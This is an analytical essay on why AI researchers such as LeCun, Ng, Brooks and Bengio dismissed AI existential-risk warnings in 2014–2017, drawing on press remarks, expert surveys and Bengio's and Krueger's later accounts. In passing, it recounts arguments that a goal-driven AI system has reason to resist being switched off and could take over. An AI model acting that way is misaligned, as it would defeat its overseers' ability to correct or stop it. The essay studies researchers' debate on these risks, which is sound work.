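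Nobody in 2015 could run an experiment on a superintelligence, and busy researchers couldn't read every book that a celebrity recommended. People who can't check a claim have to decide whom to trust, and experience is sensible evidence to use. A researcher who had spent years struggling to make programs work knew something about the difficulty of the task that Musk and Hawking did not, which was Brooks's point when he talked about getting products to work.

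How much a credential matters depends on which part of Bostrom's argument it is applied to. Machine learning researchers knew best what current systems could do, and Bostrom hardly disagreed with them about that. Their advantage in predicting when human-level AI would arrive is much less clear. Brooks opened his 2014 essay by complaining about people outside AI, yet near its end he cited the finding that experts had predicted that date no better than non-experts. Predicting what a very capable machine would do with a badly chosen objective depends partly on decision theory and economics, and a career in building robots is not obviously better preparation for that than one in philosophy.

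Credentials also help less when experts disagree. A blogger at Econlib observed that journalists could list many very clever people who were unworried about AI and many others who thought it an existential threat. In his own field, economics, he took such a split over the minimum wage to mean that nobody knew enough to say who was right. If the same held for AI, he wrote, he was "very worried". The inference is too quick, because anyone can fill two such lists whatever the balance of opinion, and his list of the worried included Musk, Hawking and Gates, who were not AI researchers. But he reasonably wanted the unworried experts to put their effort into persuading the worried ones.

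The complaint about tone also has a history. Neural networks had once been "practically a dead field" and taboo among scientists after early versions disappointed people, according to a profile of LeCun quoted in Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research*. Communications of the ACM's *Q&A* says that few people remember the technology's time "in the intellectual wilderness" better than LeCun. A warning that AI may soon overpower humanity implies that AI may soon be extraordinarily good, and researchers who had lived through one collapse of expectations had reason to dread another. However, the earlier damage came from disappointing results, and Bostrom had promised no results and no date, so the worry applies more to Musk's "increasingly probable" and the headlines than to Bostrom's book.

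Calo quotes the information scientist Solon Barocas, who had a different version of the worry. Barocas feared an "AI Policy Winter", in which governments would lose interest in regulating AI's present effects because the debate had been about doomsday.

All this gives a researcher good reason to doubt a tweet and not read the book that week, but much less reason to tell the public that the book is wrong.

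### The remarks together

The table lists the remarks discussed so far that AI researchers made from 2014 to 2017. The sample is small and was mostly chosen by reporters, who decided whom to call, what to ask and which sentences to print. The table leaves out reporters' own remarks, Calo's essay, and two undated remarks by LeCun, to the BBC and Axios, both mechanism objections. "Fiction" means a complaint that the fear comes from films or novels.

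| Speaker | Date | Occasion | Substance | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | May 2014 | Reddit question session | Timing | None |
| Brooks | Nov 2014 | Essay on his company's site | Timing | Credentials, tone, fiction |
| Etzioni | Dec 2014 | Essay on intelligence and autonomy | Mechanism, timing | None |
| Ng | Jan 2015 | Two conferences | Timing, other harms | None |
| LeCun | Jan–Mar 2015 | Answers to Popular Science | Mechanism, timing | Credentials |
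| Bengio | Jan–Mar 2015 | Answers to Popular Science | Timing, possible limits to intelligence | Tone |
| Ng | Feb 2015 | Fusion interview | Timing, other harms | None |
| LeCun | Early 2015 | IEEE Spectrum interview | Timing | Tone (hype) |
| George | Mar 2015 | Popular Science, print | Timing | Fiction |
| Littman | Mar 2015 | Quoted in Fortune | Mechanism, other harms | None |
| Etzioni | Summer 2015 | Quoted in The New Yorker | None reported | Fiction |
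| Brooks | 2015 | Essay on performance and competence | Timing | None |
| Ng | Dec 2015 | NIPS symposium | Timing | None |
| Bengio | Jan 2016 | MIT Technology Review interview | Timing, other harms | None |
| LeCun | Feb 2016 | Facebook post | Timing, mechanism | None |
| Ng | Mar 2016 | Structure Data conference | Timing, other harms | None |
| Anonymous Fellow | 2016 | Comment in Etzioni's survey | None | Person |
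| LeCun | July 2016 | Quora question session | Mechanism | None |
| Etzioni | Sept 2016 | Article on his survey | Timing | Person (by quoting the Fellow) |
| Lawrence | 2016 | Review of Bostrom's book | Intelligence left undefined | None |
| Etzioni | After Sept 2016 | Interview with Carmichael | Timing, other harms | Tone, person |
| Ng | Undated, at Baidu | Quora answer | Timing | None |
| Ng | Mar 2017 | Talk at Stanford | Other harms | Motive (borderline) |
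| LeCun | Apr 2017 | Wall Street Journal interview | Timing | None |
| Brooks | July 2017 | Event at MIT | Timing, other harms | None |
| Brooks | July 2017 | TechCrunch interview | Timing, other harms | Credentials |
| LeCun | Oct 2017 | The Verge interview | None reported | Fiction |

Twelve of the 27 remarks include a complaint about presentation, and nine of those also give a reason of substance. Only three remarks mention credentials, and two of those three are by Brooks. Of the 24 remarks that give a reason of substance, 20 include a timing objection, nine say that other harms matter more and five object to the mechanism. The three remarks without one are the Fellow's insult, Etzioni's phrase about Frankenstein and LeCun's request about pictures, though Etzioni and LeCun had both made substantive arguments elsewhere.

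The timing objection was the most common partly because of the questions reporters asked. When a reporter asks a researcher whether AI is about to run amok, the natural answer is that it won't happen soon. Ng and LeCun together also made 13 of the 27 remarks, so the totals partly reflect how often those two repeated themselves.

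## Did the quoted critics speak for the field?

The remarks in the table above don't show how many other researchers agreed, and accounts of what the others thought in private conflict. LeCun's interviewer from IEEE Spectrum believed researchers were more dismissive of the singularity in private, but Russell had the opposite impression about the danger from AI. Slate Star Codex quotes him as saying that senior people who had never shown concern were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". Each was describing the people he happened to talk to. Between 2012 and 2017, three teams gathered better evidence by asking many researchers the same questions.

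### Alexander's list

Scott Alexander's list of May 2015 shows that a reporter could have found other experts to quote. He considered only full professors with highly cited papers and respected scientists at big companies, but a strong statement about a near-term singularity was enough to put one of them on the list. David McAllester, a professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, thought machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves and called this an "incredibly dangerous scenario". When a Reddit user asked Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, about AI risk, he answered that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable". Andrew Davison, who works on robot vision at Imperial College London, took the singularity very seriously but said little about whether it would be good or bad.

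Alexander picked these people for their opinions, as he accused the journalists of doing, so his list can't show how common those opinions were. McAllester himself wrote that most computer science academics "dismiss any talk of real success in artificial intelligence".

Alexander also went back to the articles about the sceptics and found that the sceptics kept making two points. They said that human-level AI was nowhere near and nobody could see a path to it, and that anyone demanding a ban on AI research was an idiot. He agreed with both points, and said the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. He thought the two sides even both recommended having a few bright people start on the preliminary problems, without panic or bans.

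His best evidence is a fuller answer from LeCun, who said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, people still needed to "design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". LeCun wanted ethics panels for AI like those biologists had set up before genetic engineering was widely used. Eric Horvitz, a research chief at Microsoft whom the press often presented as a voice of calm, told NPR that even a small chance of such scenarios made it worth investing time and effort early.

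The first point matches the remarks collected here, most of which include a timing objection. The second is harder to match. Etzioni's warning against constraining AI comes closest, but Musk had asked for regulation and Bostrom for research, and neither had asked for a ban. Alexander's reading fits LeCun, Bengio and Horvitz well. It fits Brooks less well, because he called worrying about evil AI a waste of time and didn't suggest that a few people should do it anyway.

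According to Alexander, the real disagreement was about whether people could wait to deal with the problem until it arose. They could not in a "hard takeoff", a jump in AI ability so sudden that nobody would have time to prepare. He saw less evidence than he would have liked that most researchers with opinions understood this possibility. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, summarized Alexander's findings as agreement among AI researchers that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good. Alexander had compared only a few well-known figures, which was not enough to establish that AI researchers in general agreed.

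### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Vincent Müller and Bostrom had already surveyed a larger number of people. They sent out their questionnaire between November 2012 and the middle of 2013, before *Superintelligence* appeared and before Musk and Hawking spoke publicly about AI risk, so the answers could not be reactions to those warnings or the press coverage of them. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* describes four groups of respondents. Two came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, one on the philosophy and theory of AI and the other on AGI. The others were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

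They asked when there would be a 50 percent chance that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They also asked each person to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table gives the median year and the average percentages.

| Group | Replies | 50 percent chance by | Good or extremely good | Bad or extremely bad | Extremely bad alone |
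|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 41% | 35% | 18% |
| AGI conference | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 53% | 36% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 61% | 19% | 6% |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 60% | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 52% | 31% | 18% |

The paper's abstract reports that experts put the chance of a bad outcome at about one in three. Members of the AGI conference, who had gathered because they wanted to build general AI, gave 72 of the 170 replies and had a large influence on that figure. The most cited authors, the group most like Ng, LeCun and Bengio, put the chance at about one in five, but only 29 of them replied. Dafoe and Russell told Etzioni that more than half of this group gave at least a 15 percent chance of harm, which could be as few as 15 people.

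Someone who thought the subject silly would be unlikely to fill in the questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known AI critic, refused to, calling it biased and "a waste of time". To see how much this mattered, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of the people who had not replied. Three then answered, and the two most cited of them expected human-level AI earlier than their group's average. This is weak evidence, because the other 25 still refused, and they probably include the people most annoyed by the questions.

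Müller and Bostrom avoided the terms "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because these might have linked their questionnaire to particular groups, and coined the phrase "high-level machine intelligence" instead. But their invitation gave the full title of Bostrom's forthcoming book, which included the word "Dangers".

Some researchers had this worry before any of these people became famous. In 1972, the computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 British and American colleagues and asked some of them about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those asked called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

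### The 2016 survey

A much better sample came from the two leading machine learning conferences, NIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either conference in 2015, and 352 of them (21 percent) replied. The results appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The survey took place about two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and each respondent saw a random selection of the questions.

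The survey team tried not to attract only people with strong views. According to *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017), the invitation offered money and said only that the questions were about progress in the field. People learned only after starting that they would be asked to estimate the chance of human extinction, and three quarters of those who agreed to take part reached that question.

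The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. The other medians were 10 percent for a bad effect, 20 percent for a neutral one, 25 percent for a good one and 20 percent for an extremely good one. At least half of those who answered therefore put the chance of an extremely bad effect at 5 percent or more, though Grace (2017) noted in *Some survey results!* that people may be bad at using small probabilities. Müller and Bostrom's earlier figure of 8 percent for the most cited authors was a mean, which a few very worried people can raise, so the lower median does not show that researchers had become less worried.

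The respondents were more doubtful about an intelligence explosion. Half gave the argument for one a 40 percent chance or less of being broadly correct, and 29 percent gave it more than a 60 percent chance. Bengio's suggestion that intelligence might run into a wall was therefore close to a common view.

Grace's team also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with what it was doing already. Of the respondents, 47 percent said more, 41 percent said about the same, and 11 percent said less. Few of them would have supported Ng's complaint that policymakers were spending resources on a phantom problem. But the team defined safety research broadly, including work on making algorithms easier for people to interpret, and a researcher could want much more of that without having any interest in Bostrom's argument.

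### Were the critics typical in their dates?

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, suspected that the AGI enthusiasts in Müller and Bostrom's survey had made human-level AI look closer than it was. In January and February 2017, he put the survey's question about when human-level AI would arrive to authors from two general AI conferences, robotics experts, and readers of a news article about a program that had beaten top poker players. He reported the results in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017).

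| Group | Replies | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of the article | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The AI and robotics experts gave similar dates, but the readers expected human-level AI more than twenty years sooner. So the critics were right that the public thought it was closer than the experts did, at least if readers of an article about poker-playing machines represent the public. Half of the robotics experts saw at least an even chance of it by 2065, much sooner than the centuries Brooks expected. But they were estimating when a machine could do most jobs, while Brooks was estimating when one would want to harm people and know how. LeCun's "decades" was closer to the middle of his field's estimates.

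These forecast years are not very reliable. When Grace's team asked in which year there would be a 50 percent chance of machines that outdo people at every task, the median answer was 40 years away. The team asked other respondents about several particular jobs first and then about all occupations, and their median answer was 90 years. Machines that outdo people at every task would also outdo them in every occupation, so the second date can't logically be later than the first. Respondents also seldom realised how widely their colleagues disagreed, and more than half guessed that their own views differed "not much" from those of the typical AI researcher.

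Answers also varied by where respondents had taken their first degree. Those who had taken it in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, compared with about 74 years for those who had taken it in North America. Nearly all the critics quoted in the press worked in North America, although several had studied elsewhere. Reporters who called laboratories in Beijing might have heard fewer researchers say that such machines were centuries away.

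### What researchers made of Russell's argument

The 2016 survey bears most directly on the difference between substance and presentation because it gave researchers a passage from Russell's essay about badly chosen objectives. The passage was a calm statement by a fellow AI researcher, and it began by saying that the concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. It didn't mention a date, a demon or a robot, though it still referred to King Midas and the genie. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording of the three questions that followed, and Grace and her colleagues' paper gives the answers.

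| Question | Lowest answer | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the argument point at an important problem? | Not a real problem: 11% | Not an important problem: 19% | Moderately important: 31% | Very important: 34% | Among the most important in the field: 5% |
| How valuable is it to work on today, compared with other problems in AI? | Much less: 22% | Less: 41% | As valuable: 28% | More: 7% | Much more: 1.4% |
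| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | Much easier: 7% | Easier: 19% | As hard: 42% | Harder: 23% | Much harder: 10% |

Only 11 percent of these researchers said the problem was not real, and 70 percent called it at least moderately important, so the critics who treated the danger as a confusion did not speak for most of them. But 63 percent agreed with Ng and Brooks that working on it today was less valuable than working on other problems in AI.

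Thirty percent denied that the problem was real or important, and 63 percent rated work on it as less valuable than other work. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33 percent accepted the problem and still gave that rating, because those who denied it can make up at most 30 of the 63 points. The true figure could be as high as 63 percent.

This roughly fits the timing objection and the objection that other things matter more. Russell's passage left out most of what the critics complained about in Musk and Hawking. Complaints about presentation might explain why someone laughed at a headline in 2015, but they don't easily explain why someone who had read Russell's own words, and agreed that they described a real problem, preferred to work on something else.

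There is less evidence that most researchers shared LeCun's confidence in engineers. If they had, most would probably have rated the problem easier than other problems in AI, but only 26 percent did, and 33 percent rated it harder.

In a June 2017 post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander was puzzled that so many people could accept the argument and not act on it. He disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend. To estimate how many researchers thought that AI might come soon, that its abilities might grow explosively and that its goals might go wrong, he multiplied the shares who held each belief and got about 14 percent. Only 5 percent, however, called the problem one of the most important in the field. His method assumes that the three beliefs are unrelated, as he partly acknowledged, and "soon" meant only a one-in-ten chance within ten years. He compared the researchers to people who agree that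 they ought to give their spare money to the poor but don't, partly because it would make them look weird.

Bayesian Investor's *Why Don't AI Researchers Panic?* (2017), a blog post, offered several other explanations. The blogger's favourite was that researchers expected the risk to be easier to handle later, when they understood AI better. He guessed that this explained 30 to 60 percent of the puzzle. The post also described a hypothetical researcher who believes in a 5 percent risk of extinction, sees a 0.01 percent chance that he could remove it, and thinks that trying would put his job at 50 percent risk. His effort would have a five-in-a-million chance of saving humanity (0.05 × 0.0001), so it makes sense only if he values humanity at least 100,000 times as much as his job. The numbers are invented, but they show how someone could take the argument seriously and still not act on it,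 without any complaint about Musk.

The low rating may also be less hostile than it looks. Alexander thought both sides wanted a few bright people working on the problem. A researcher with that view could honestly choose "less valuable" because he didn't think another person should join them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that when AI Impacts put the same question to researchers again in 2023, 54 percent chose one of the two highest ratings for importance, but respondents still did not generally think the problem more valuable to work on than others.

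### What the survey could not measure

Grace's team did not ask about tone, and every respondent who saw these questions read the same passage. Without a comparison group that read Musk's tweet instead, nobody can say whether the calm wording raised agreement a great deal or hardly at all. By 2016 the respondents had seen more than a year of headlines, and some may still have been irritated by them when they answered.

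The passage was also milder than Bostrom's book. It said that the solution a machine finds "may be highly undesirable", and it left out a phrase in Russell's essay about "species-ending problems". Respondents could agree that this was an important problem without agreeing that AI might kill everyone. Three of the five answers began with "yes", which may have nudged people towards agreement. A third of the respondents said they had thought little or very little about when such machines would arrive, so some answers may have been first impressions.

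Four out of five of the researchers the team contacted did not reply. The paper calls the differences between repliers and non-repliers small, but the non-repliers had on average 65 percent more citations and had spent about eleven years in the field instead of nine. Senior, highly cited researchers like LeCun and Bengio were therefore somewhat less likely to reply. Citations and seniority did not predict the dates that researchers forecast, but the paper does not say whether they predicted opinions about Russell's argument. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports later complaints that AI Impacts' surveys had too few respondents to represent the field, and that its staff had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. The 2016 survey had support from Bostrom's institute, the Future of Life Institute and a charitable funder called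 the Open Philanthropy Project, so the team was hardly neutral, though none of them would have wanted the 63 percent result.

The question closest to the issue of presentation was an open one about what people who worried about AI most misunderstood. In *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, Grace (2017) sorted the 74 written replies, some into more than one category. Thirty-two entries said that the worriers overestimated present AI or underestimated how far it was from general AI. Seven blamed fiction, five blamed poor reporting, and six said that people wrongly expected AI to be humanlike or sentient, a mistake that could have come from fiction or reporting. The researchers mostly thought that much of the concern was due to misunderstandings, but the question did not specify whose concern. As Grace pointed out, Russell and a reporter writing about killer robots are unlikely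 to be making the same mistake.

Grace accepted some of the criticism and concluded that general AI was probably further away than she had thought. She also suspected that the researchers had misunderstood the disagreement. It seemed to her that AI researchers often take it for granted that nobody should worry about something decades before it is likely to happen, so they assume that anyone who is worried expects dangerous AI soon, and they respond by explaining how little current systems can do.

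## What reasons do researchers give when they look back?

Grace's survey counted researchers' answers but could not show the reasons behind them. Yoshua Bengio and David Krueger, who worked in the same Montreal laboratory, have since explained their thinking at length. Bengio was one of the researchers reporters kept quoting. Krueger joined Bengio's laboratory as a master's student in 2013, already afraid that AI might cause human extinction, and Bengio was one of his supervisors. Both now warn the public about AI, and both have had years to make their accounts neater.

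### What Bengio says he believed

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), Bengio listed the arguments that had let him discount the danger. He had thought human-level AI was plausible but "decades to centuries away". The systems in his laboratory were so much less capable than people that he found it hard to feel threatened. He expected society to benefit greatly from AI well before it became dangerous. Because he thought human-level AI was so distant, he imagined it would work quite differently from current methods, which made it hard to see how anyone could design safety measures for it.

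The last of these is close to Ng's complaint that he did not know how to work on the problem productively. Bengio restated it in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from the same year. One question there asks whether anybody could have worked out airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers, and Bengio replies that he "used to think exactly like this". He says this about none of the other objections on the list of 22, which include the claims that people could unplug a dangerous machine and that machines need not have survival instincts.

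He replies to his former self that people have proposed controls on technologies before knowing their exact form, as with atomic power in the 1910s and the rules on biological agents, which do not depend on naming the pathogen. Licensing, audits and reporting duties can apply to almost anything. This is a decent answer for a government, but it would have been less useful to a machine learning researcher in 2015 who wanted a problem to work on and could not have written a paper about licensing.

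Bengio's 2016 interview with MIT Technology Review is a useful check on these recollections because he gave it before he changed his mind. He made the same objection about timing then and expressed the same preference for nearer problems. He gave no dates, and his later accounts of the timeline he used to expect vary a little, with decades to centuries in one and 20 to 100 years in the other. Judging by Walsh's 2017 survey, either range would have been ordinary among his colleagues.

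Bengio also seems to have had a reason that does not appear in his published remarks from 2014 to 2017. In an autumn 2023 interview, recorded by the journalist Garrison Lovely in *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, he said that if somebody had asked him five or ten years earlier whether AI smarter than people would be dangerous, he might have answered that "we'll just build them so that they will do what we want". This is the mechanism objection, much as LeCun held it. Bengio was guessing about his past view, but people rarely claim a naive opinion they never held.

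### Why Russell's book was not enough

Bengio read Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* before publication. According to his August account, he understood the argument about badly chosen objectives intellectually, and it made him more aware of a possible existential risk. But he still believed that AI research was good for science and society and needed only adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He thought the existential danger deserved attention but would matter only in the distant future.

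Bengio understood the case for AI risk when one of the field's best-known figures set it out without talk of demons, but he continued with his existing work. His reaction resembles that of the researchers in the 2016 survey who called Russell's problem real but rated work on it as less valuable than other work.

The book did influence Bengio, though. He told Lovely that after reading it he began to see that making AI do what people want was "not so easy". He had held two separate beliefs, that builders could make a powerful machine obey and that they had plenty of time to learn how. Either was enough to reassure him, so he became worried only when he later changed his estimate of when such machines would arrive.

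| What Bengio had believed | What weakened the belief | When |
|---|---|---|
| Builders will make AI do what they want | Russell's book | From 2019 |
| Human-level AI is decades to centuries away | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Winter and spring 2023 |
| Nobody can design safety for unknown systems | The same two systems, because he now expected their successors to work in a similar way | 2023 |

His expectation that the benefits would come first depended on the long timescale, and it went too.

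When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. The program had mostly mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had spent almost a decade trying to add to deep learning. He thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and mainly used more computing power, longer training, and more or better data. Ng, Brooks and Bengio himself had all argued that the field needed a new idea. As far as Bengio could tell, a good part of the gap had now closed without one, and he was working on a method that he hoped would close the rest.

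His new estimate was 5 to 20 years. He gives it 90 percent confidence in the August account and 95 percent in the questions and answers, so the exact percentage isn't very informative.

By his own account, Bengio only then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He told Lovely that people have to read about the subject before they begin to understand the risks, which "otherwise seem futile". A researcher who thinks the danger is a century off has little reason to do that reading, and without it he is likely to keep his other reasons for not worrying. Bengio's objection about timing seems to have kept him from re-examining his objection about mechanism.

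It is hard to tell how much the new evidence about timelines changed Bengio's mind, because other researchers were also becoming alarmed that spring. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Having company must have made it easier for him to speak. But Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were the first signatories, so he was leading the others at least as much as following them.

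### A belief or an excuse?

Bengio has since become harder on himself. In an interview recorded on 16 April 2026 with Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger lay far in the future. He was working to make AI smarter, he said, and "you want to feel good about your work". When Wiblin asked whether he really thought that was the reason, Bengio said yes. He also said it was not money.

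Yampolskiy had suspected that salaries, reputations and stock options kept researchers from seeing the risk. Bengio confirms that a motive influenced researchers, but he names a different one that a professor who owned no stock could also have.

Yoshua Bengio was already writing in 2023 about looking the other way and about the human tendency to find comfort in reassuring arguments. Time reported that year that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He compared the experience to being told, after a life of acting well, that you have been building a bomb. In a late 2026 CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he says he should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier and that, like most people, he had concentrated on the good side of his work.

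When his timescale shortened in 2023, he looked for another reason not to worry. He told Wiblin that for a while he hoped somebody would have a reassuring answer, and that he talked to people who expected things to go well. They did not convince him, and he stopped feeling reassured. This suggests that his belief in a long timescale was more than an excuse and that his comfort really had depended on it. The wish to feel good about his work explains why he examined that belief so little while it was convenient.

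The reasons he gives in his August account don't include Musk, demons or the newspapers, although in 2015 he complained to Popular Science about fear-mongering. Perhaps that complaint had little to do with his inaction. He may also have preferred to forget it, since he now writes that ridiculing other people's views as science fiction is incompatible with an open mind.

Bengio remembers his earlier views differently in different conversations. In the questions and answers, he says he has been interested in "the topic" for about a decade. A few months later, he told Lovely that he had not paid much attention to his student's worries over the same decade. When Wiblin reminded him that he had called such fears "ridiculous" to The New York Times in 2019, Bengio thought he must have meant the *Terminator* story, including its time travel. In September 2026, according to AFP's report in The Straits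 Times, *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*, he said that people like him had been expecting this for a long time, though by his own dating he had been expecting it for less than four years.

Bengio's account of his past makes him look worse, which is a reason to believe it, since people who revise their past usually make themselves look better. But the admission is also useful to him now, because it suggests that colleagues who are still unworried may be avoiding the issue for the same reason he did. Wiblin doubted that psychological explanations would win over anyone on the other side, since he finds it frustrating and unpersuasive when people tell him he has read too much science fiction. Bengio agreed that one has to answer the arguments one by one.

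### The same years from a student's side

Krueger shortened his estimate of the time to human-level AI ten years before his supervisor, Bengio, did. In late 2012 he took Hinton's online course on neural networks, learned what the image-recognition network from Hinton's group had just achieved, and cut his estimate from at least a century to a couple of decades. Some of Bengio's papers and videos had helped to convince him. Bengio cut his own estimate by nearly the same amount in 2023, also after a surprising demonstration.

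Krueger says he arrived in Montreal expecting that the experts would have good reasons not to worry, would be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or would not have thought about it. He recalls that they mostly had not thought about it.

He also met a few of the second sort, and Bengio knows of some. When Lovely brought up reports that Google co-founder Larry Page considered arguments against building superintelligence "speciesist", Bengio replied that Richard Sutton had made the same case. Sutton was on Scott Alexander's 2015 list of experts who took superintelligence or its risks seriously. So an expert who expected superintelligence might be no more worried about it than Brooks was, though for quite different reasons.

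The first conversation on the subject that Krueger remembers took place over drinks. A labmate asked what would happen once superhuman AI existed, and Krueger answered that he thought it would eat the earth. Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy, and he remembers that they also seemed surprised that anybody had a view. His answer was very different from the calm passage in the 2016 survey, so their looks are poor evidence of what they would have thought of the argument itself.

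The debate grew louder after Bostrom's book came out. Krueger recalls that virtually all AI researchers were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation. He remembers Bengio attributing the reported worries to people who "read too much science fiction". Bengio went on Radio Canada to play down the danger, then sent the broadcast to the laboratory's mailing list with an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's open letter.

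Krueger replied to the whole list that he agreed more with the alarmists. The thread drew 66 replies, including 21 from him and 11 from Bengio. In his first message he quoted a point from the research document that accompanied the letter, that a system that chooses the best actions for completing a task has reason to avoid being switched off. He added that nobody yet knew how to build a shutdown button that such a system would reliably leave alone. He accepted that the press distorted things but thought the public attention was worth it. He also complained that the document lacked urgency, probably because its writers wanted wide support.

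This was Bostrom's instrumental convergence, in a technical form, from a member of Bengio's own laboratory, so Bengio had been given the argument about four years before he read Russell's book. One of his replies in person during those weeks was that whales have bigger brains than people and are not superintelligent. Krueger cites it as an example of how poor the counterarguments were. It is a fair reply to the claim that more hardware automatically produces more intelligence, and it fits Bengio's remark to Popular Science that intelligence might run into a wall, but it does not address what a capable system would do with an off switch.

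Krueger and Bengio agree that Krueger brought the worry to Bengio and that Bengio did not act on it, but they differ about how much notice Bengio took. Bengio remembers paying little attention, while Krueger remembers a long argument. Eleven messages is more than most of the quoted critics ever wrote in answer to anyone, and would ordinarily count as engagement. Both memories may be right, if Bengio argued for a few weeks and then returned to work he enjoyed. Krueger has reproduced his own opening message but not Bengio's replies, so the number of messages is easier to trust than any impression of their tone.

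Bengio's and Krueger's accounts are also not independent. Bengio thanks Krueger in the acknowledgements of his August account, and told Wiblin that Krueger had exposed him to these thoughts. Krueger has been a campaigner throughout, and says he initiated the 2023 statement on extinction. He describes being mocked and then vindicated, which gives him reason to remember the other side's worst arguments best.

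Krueger thinks researchers were happy to dismiss the danger and took up the subject only because the publicity made them feel they had to defend themselves. The sequence of events in Montreal fits this. He remembers few conversations before the book and weeks or months of them afterwards, and Bengio's broadcast and email were both responses to press coverage. Krueger notes that Russell was speaking out at about the same time and got less attention. If Krueger is right, the loud warnings that the critics disliked started the discussion, although it began as a rebuttal.

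"Only" is too strong, because a few researchers would discuss the danger if asked. Krueger's email recommended a series of online interviews in which researchers, including Jürgen Schmidhuber and Shane Legg, gave their opinions on AI risk. Müller and Bostrom had got answers from 29 of the most cited authors before the book appeared. Publicity probably did more to reach the researchers who had never been asked, but it reached them when they were feeling defensive.

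### Taboo, or just not a subject

In *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio*, an October 2023 interview in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Bengio discussed "taboos among AI researchers". He told Lovely that in the machine learning community the risk "was not a subject". People avoid a taboo because they know what will happen if they mention it, whereas a topic that is not a subject never occurs to them. Krueger remembers both. His labmates were surprised in the bar, and later, he says, virtually everyone he talked to mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering.

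A taboo weighs more on students than on professors, because students depend on senior colleagues for references, co-authors and jobs. When Bengio used the word "fear-mongering" in a magazine, he was giving an opinion about publicity, and he also had substantive objections. A student who agreed with the people he was criticising would have noticed mainly that word, because students can't easily tell which of a professor's complaints is the serious one. So a remark about tone could have kept younger people quiet even if it made no difference to the professor who made it.

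Bengio was a senior researcher with tenure and fame, so ridicule could do him little harm. His difficulty came later, when, he writes, accepting the danger of AI meant questioning the value of his work and his sense of his own worth.

Ridicule did not end Krueger's career. He contradicted his supervisor 21 times in front of the whole group, then stayed for a doctorate with Bengio's colleague Aaron Courville, so Bengio's laboratory evidently tolerated dissent. But Krueger kept speaking up, and other students may have shared his worry, seen how people treated him and chosen another topic. Those students probably have not written about it, and there is no good way to count them.

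Bengio told Lovely, with a laugh, that he guessed 0.1 percent of the machine learning community used to pay attention to existential risk and that perhaps 5 percent did by late 2023. Of the 1,634 researchers Grace's team contacted in 2016, 0.1 percent would be one or two people, yet 5 percent of those who answered the question placed Russell's problem among the most important in the field. Bengio's first figure may be much too low, but more likely, agreeing with a paragraph in a survey is very different from paying attention to the problem.

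### Hinton's reason, and the colleagues who did not move

Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, became more worried at about the same time as Bengio. Bengio credits him with arguing, in a talk in Cambridge in May 2023, that if machines ever work on the same principles as human intelligence, they will automatically be better than people, because digital hardware calculates exactly and can pass on what it has learned far faster. Speech carries about 39 bits a second, so reading aloud a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, would take about 13,000 years. Two computers with a fast connection can exchange those parameters in minutes or hours, so many copies of one model can learn from different data and pool the results.

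Bostrom had already listed the advantages of software over brains in 2014, including that it is easy to copy. But Hinton and Bengio could now apply this point to systems they knew, whereas in 2014 it had been about machines that nobody could describe. Their changes of mind are not fully independent evidence, because Bengio had listened to Hinton before he wrote his own account.

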